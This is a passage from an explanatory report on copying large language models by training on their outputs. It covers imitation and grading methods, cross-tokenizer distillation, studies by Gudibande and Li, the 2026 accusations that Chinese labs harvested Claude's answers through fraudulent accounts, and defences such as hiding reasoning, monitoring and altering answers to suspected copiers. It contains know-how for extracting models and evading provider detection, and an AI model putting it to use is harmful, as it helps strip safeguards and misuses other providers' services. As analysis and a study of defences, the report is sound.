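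Query numbers also differ between experiments and commercial practice. Most experiments used fewer than 50,000 queries, and many used between 10,000 and 50,000. In a survey of practitioners that the reviewers cite, the most common answer was that outsiders couldn't query the model at all. Unlimited queries came second, and some models allowed fewer than 100 or fewer than 1,000. For models with these low limits, results for 1,000 queries are more relevant than those for 45,000. The best copy that Oliynyk's group made with 1,000 queries, using only labels and randomly chosen original data, disagreed with its target on about 17% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures. The MixMatch copy that Jagielski's group made with 1,000 queries disagreed with its target on only about 9%, but that copier had confidence scores and all the target's training pictures.

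## Does the method work on large language models?

The experiments so far mostly concern classifiers that choose one answer from a short list. A *large language model*, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes its answers and will attempt almost any request. Training another model on those answers changes its behaviour, sometimes with very little data. Whether it also gains the target's abilities depends on what it could already do and which answers the copier collects.

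### Text in, text out

Language models easily meet the format requirement. They all accept and return text, so any of them can train on any other's answers.

Inside each model, a *tokeniser* still converts text into numbers. It cuts the text into pieces called *tokens*, which come from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each with its number in that vocabulary. Developers build their own tokenisers, so two models can cut the same word differently. The table gives an invented example for "lighthouse".

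| Model | Tokens | Probability of each token, given the text before it | Probability of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | light, house | 0.2, 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Substitute | li, ghth, ouse | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1 |

Training on text avoids the problem. The service returns the word "lighthouse", and the substitute's tokeniser cuts it again in its own way. If $x$ is the question and $t_1, \dots, t_m$ are the tokens of the target's answer after this second cut, the loss is

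$$L = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log g(t_j \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1}).$$

This is the earlier loss for hard labels, applied once per token.

Matching probabilities is harder. The equivalent of a classifier's confidence scores would be the target's probability for every token in its vocabulary at every step. These can't be matched one to one with the substitute's probabilities if the two models split text into different tokens. For example, the target might give the token "light" a probability of 0.2, while the substitute has no such token and gives 0.4 to "li", which also begins other words. The two numbers aren't comparable, even if both models give the whole word the same probability.

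Boizard and colleagues (2024) proposed a partial solution in *Towards Cross-Tokenizer Distillation*. They keep the text loss and add a term that sorts each model's probabilities from largest to smallest before comparing them:

$$\sum_{i} \big|\,p_{(i)} - q_{(i)}\,\big|,$$

where $p_{(i)}$ is the target's $i$-th largest probability at a given step, $q_{(i)}$ is the substitute's, and zeros fill up the shorter list. If the target's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the substitute's are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the term equals 0.2. Sorting removes the need for a shared vocabulary, but it also discards which token each probability belonged to. A substitute that gives 0.7 to "no" matches a target that gives 0.7 to "yes", and only the text loss can correct it. The steps also stop lining up once the tokenisers have cut a word into different numbers of pieces.

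Such methods mainly help people who run the teacher themselves. Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that commercial services don't expose what this technical form of distillation needs. Someone copying a closed model therefore trains on its text, much as a copier without scores trains on labels. But a written answer can hold far more information than a label. A label for one of ten digits carries at most 3.3 bits, while 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could carry up to about 8,300. The real figure is much lower because most text is fairly predictable, but a substitute can still learn a good deal from one query to a language model.

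### Writing answers and grading them

A copier can train the substitute to reproduce the target's answers (*imitation*) or have the target score answers the substitute writes (*grading*). When grading, the target is a labelling oracle in the strict sense, since it returns a label for any question and answer it receives.

Suppose the substitute writes four answers to a geometry problem, and the target scores them 2, 4, 7 and 9 out of 10. The average is 5.5. A simple form of reinforcement learning then minimises

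$$-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} (r_i - \bar r)\,\log g(y_i \mid x),$$

where $r_i$ is the score of answer $y_i$ and $\bar r$ is the average score. The four answers get weights of $-3.5$, $-1.5$, $1.5$ and $3.5$, so training makes the last two more likely and the first two less likely. None of the target's own writing enters the training set. The copier could also train a separate *reward model* to predict the target's scores, which would be a substitute for the target as a grader.

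A substitute trained by imitation learns to write what the target would write, mistakes included. If the target instead grades the substitute's answers, the substitute learns to produce answers that the target grades highly. These could include answers the target would not have found, since checking a proof is often easier than discovering one. A model trained on grades might therefore become very good at geometry while its answers look nothing like the target's.

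Using another model as a grader also suits the way developers now train their best models. Lambert explains in Interconnects that most of the computing time in reinforcement learning goes to generating attempts, and that the model in training has to produce them itself. Developers can therefore use another model to grade those attempts, but not to supply them.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of using Claude as a reward model by having it grade answers against set criteria. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report published in September, makes similar claims about two other Chinese companies, Zhipu and Xiaomi. In one campaign, according to Anthropic, Zhipu collected solutions to computer-security challenges from another American company's model and used Claude mainly to grade them.

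### From BERT to ChatGPT

Krishna and colleagues showed in *Thieves on Sesame Street!* (2020) that substitute training worked on services built from BERT, a pre-trained language model that Google had released. The owners of these services adapt BERT to one task, such as answering questions about a passage or judging whether one sentence follows from another. The services return labels or short extracts, so they are closer to classifiers than to chatbots.

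The copier in these experiments also started from a public pre-trained model and needed no real data for the task. Random sequences of words, arranged by simple rules to suit each task, were enough to train working copies. Krishna's group put the cost at a few hundred dollars and found the copies only slightly worse than their targets. The result resembles the *Copycat CNN* experiment with pictures of lorries. Copying also worked when the target and the substitute used different sizes of BERT. Leaving out the pre-training reduced the quality of the copies much more than mismatching the architectures did.

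The question is harder for chatbots because they have no single task. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, distinguished imitating a model on one task from imitating it across everything it does. For broad imitation, they collected ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online, including about 50,000 from the website ShareGPT. For the single-task version, they had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a standard test of facts found in Wikipedia. They then fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters.

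The broad copies looked excellent at first. About 70 paid raters compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal or better. The results of the factual test were less favorable.

| Starting model | No imitation | After broad conversations | After targeted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17% | 10% | 22% |
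| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20% | 15% | 27% |

ChatGPT scored 31% on the same test. Targeted imitation closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger LLaMA and ChatGPT, while broad imitation made both LLaMA models worse. Training on more conversations didn't improve scores on the group's tests of general knowledge or programming either, but starting with a larger model did.

The copies had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the unmodified LLaMA also used one 13% of the time and the most heavily trained copy 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% for the unmodified LLaMA to 98% for that copy. In one example, a copy explained a machine-learning method with a neat introduction, list and summary, but got the content completely wrong, which raters without expert knowledge could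 easily miss.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model's abilities come mainly from its pre-training, and that fine-tuning teaches it to use knowledge it already has. To change this, a copier would have to collect roughly as much data as pre-training uses.

The factual scores may exaggerate the contrast, however. Natural Questions answers are usually marked by exact match, so a model trained on chatty conversations may lose the mark because it puts the right name inside a paragraph. A model trained on 6,000 short answers has practised the required format. Some of the loss in one column and the gain in the other could therefore come from the form of the answers, and the researchers suspected that conversational training conflicted with the tests. This makes the table a poor measure of how many facts the copies gained, though it doesn't explain why they didn't improve on the other tests.

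### Does the 2023 finding still hold?

The limits of training on another model's answers apply less to reasoning than to facts. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on 17,000 long worked solutions by stronger models. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 16.7% to 56.7%, or from 5 to 17 of the 30 problems.

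Li's group then damaged the training data in different ways to see what the student was learning. Training on solutions that ended in a wrong answer lowered accuracy by only 3.2% compared with training on correct ones. Shuffling or deleting steps did far more harm. The student seems to have learned how to structure a long solution, including when to check a step or go back, and to have relied on its pre-training for the mathematics.

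That is still a kind of style, but it helps solve problems. It also fits the explanation from 2023, because a student can only draw out knowledge it already has, and the Qwen model had probably learned much more mathematics than the LLaMA models of two years earlier.

DeepSeek reported a related comparison in January 2025. It trained one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, a stronger model, and trained another with large-scale reinforcement learning instead. The model trained on R1's examples scored 72.6% on the same competition, and the one trained with reinforcement learning scored 47.0%.

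In both experiments the students had access to the teacher's full reasoning, and mathematics is an unusually favourable subject because long written reasoning helps so much with it. Neither experiment showed that a student can learn many facts missing from its pre-training. "Style more than ability" is still a fair description of what a weak model learns from ordinary conversations, but it no longer describes what a strong model learns from worked reasoning.

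Copies can also learn to refuse harmful requests. ChatGPT often declined them, and the copies that Gudibande and colleagues made learned to do the same, which made their output less toxic. Anthropic's September report instead warns that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to models distilled from it. The training data may explain the difference, because ordinary conversations include refusals but a million programming exercises include hardly any. A copy also can't learn a filter that runs outside the target, because the filter isn't part of the target's answers.

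### The allegations of 2026

OpenAI complained first, writing to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February to accuse DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes the letter, in which OpenAI said Chinese developers had moved from collecting written reasoning to combining generated data, large-scale data cleaning and training on preferences.

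Eleven days later, Anthropic accused three companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The prompts concentrated on reasoning, programming and the use of software tools.

The numbers in Anthropic's September report are much larger. The daily averages below are totals divided by the number of days, with "between May and July" counted as 92 days.

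| Company | Exchanges Anthropic attributes to it | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

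Anthropic also names SenseTime and MiniMax but gives no count for either. It alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and kept exchanges for training. Such requests would be ideal for training a substitute, since they come from the people it will later serve. The customers, who included engineers handling company passwords, could not have known where their data went.

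In a joint advisory the same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad) of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, but Anthropic's account of Moonshot mentions Opus, an older line of Claude models, not Fable.

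The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered a request for comment when Fox News published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* in February. Gokce's *China says AI progress driven by 'self-reliance'* (2026) reported that after a White House official accused Moonshot in July, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman attributed China's progress to "self-reliance" and objected to politicising technology. By September, China was threatening "countermeasures" if the United States used the allegations to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

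American companies also train on the answers of models they don't own. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, cites Elon Musk's courtroom testimony that xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models and that AI companies generally distil one another's models. Sokhansanj thinks the Chinese cases differ in their scale and in the use of false identities to gain access. He doubts that distillation itself counts as theft under American law.

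### How much did the answers help?

An owner's records can show that someone queried its model, but not how the answers affected another model. The evidence that the queries took place is fairly strong, though most of it comes from interested parties. Anthropic says that it traced the February campaigns through network addresses, payment data and request data, and that other companies saw the same actors on their own services. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports limits on selling them chips, and outsiders can't check its logs.

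The evidence for the second claim is much weaker. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called the improvements "meaningful" and "substantial" in his interview with Fox News, but the company could not quantify them precisely. In September Anthropic added that distillation brought "significant uplift" in its own research, with fewer exchanges than the accused companies had collected, but it published no scores, model sizes or comparison. The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' work and infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale reflects the companies' effort and is only weak evidence of how much they gained.

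In Interconnects, Lambert tried to estimate the effect of the February campaigns. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. For Moonshot and MiniMax together, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. That amount could meaningfully improve a model, since Olmo 3, which he helped train, used 20 billion tokens at the comparable stage. But he doubted it was crucial. Answers from a stronger model sometimes make a student worse, and fitting them into a company's own training is a research problem.

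On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. But Anthropic says the companies also used Claude to clean data, build training environments and write software, so only part of any such total would be answers to imitate.

In July Sokhansanj cited DeepSeek as a reason for doubt, because its models were among China's strongest even though it had made far fewer queries than the other two companies. The September figures weaken this argument, since they put DeepSeek's exchanges over two weeks at about 80 times the number Anthropic had reported in February. They don't refute it, because queries made in July 2026 can't explain the strength of models DeepSeek had already released.

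The dispute over Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to judge from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on another model's answers. Moonshot introduced K3 on 16 July, and within days users were sharing a screenshot in which it called itself Claude. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, then found that K3 did this in a significant share of its answers. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other researchers objected that the accusers had shown no evidence of distillation, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

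A model that calls itself Claude has probably trained on some of Claude's text, but that text is all over the internet. If Anthropic is right that Moonshot was forwarding requests to Claude, some of the answers may also have really come from Claude. Running K3 from its published weights would rule out forwarding, but it wouldn't show how much K3 had gained from training on Claude's text.

A proper test would train the same model twice, once on the target's answers and once, as a control, on the best data available without them. Jagielski's group used a similar control for image classifiers. Only the accused companies could run this test on their own models, but outsiders could run it on open ones. Sokhansanj proposes that CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, study whether distillation improves dangerous abilities or removes safeguards, and whether open models already offer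 the same help.

### Monitoring, access and hidden reasoning

Owners of language models defend them in much the same ways as owners of classifiers, but pay more attention to who is asking. Anthropic explains that a single request for expert data analysis looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it from coordinated accounts don't. It looks for such patterns, checks the identity of some customers more closely, and shares what it learns with other companies. The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. A customer wrongly suspected of copying would then get worse answers without knowing it, though they would notice a refusal.

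The defence particular to language models is to hide or summarise the reasoning that many of them now write out before they answer. Suppose a customer asks for $17 \times 24$. The answer, 408, is useful on its own, but a student model learns more from the steps $17 \times 20 = 340$, $17 \times 4 = 68$ and $340 + 68 = 408$, because each one is easy to reproduce and the method works for other numbers. Withholding the steps is like returning a label without its scores, though losing the steps matters less to most customers than losing the scores would to a clinic.

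The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes an October 2026 post in which Anthropic calls transcripts of Claude's reasoning the most valuable data for copiers. Sokhansanj wrote in July that there was no evidence that distillers had obtained full private reasoning, but Anthropic said in September that several companies had obtained some of it.

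The October post claims that copiers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic also reports that its filter wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. At that rate, a developer who sends 50,000 requests a day could lose up to 50 of them. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that the company has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September, and that several developers have had to change their software to suit the new restrictions.

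The figures come from Anthropic's internal evaluations, and the company admits that it doesn't know how long the defences will hold. The figures also cover only reasoning, and a copier can still train on final answers. An owner can count only the harvesting it detects. Even a real 90% cut, if applied to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, would leave about 15 million, nearly as many as Anthropic attributed to all three companies in February.

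Lambert argues in Interconnects that companies can hardly stop distillation while they sell access to their best models, and that the alternative is to offer those models only inside their own products. Doing so would not remove answers that are already public. Gudibande's group collected tens of thousands of ChatGPT's answers from public websites and chat servers without sending OpenAI any queries.
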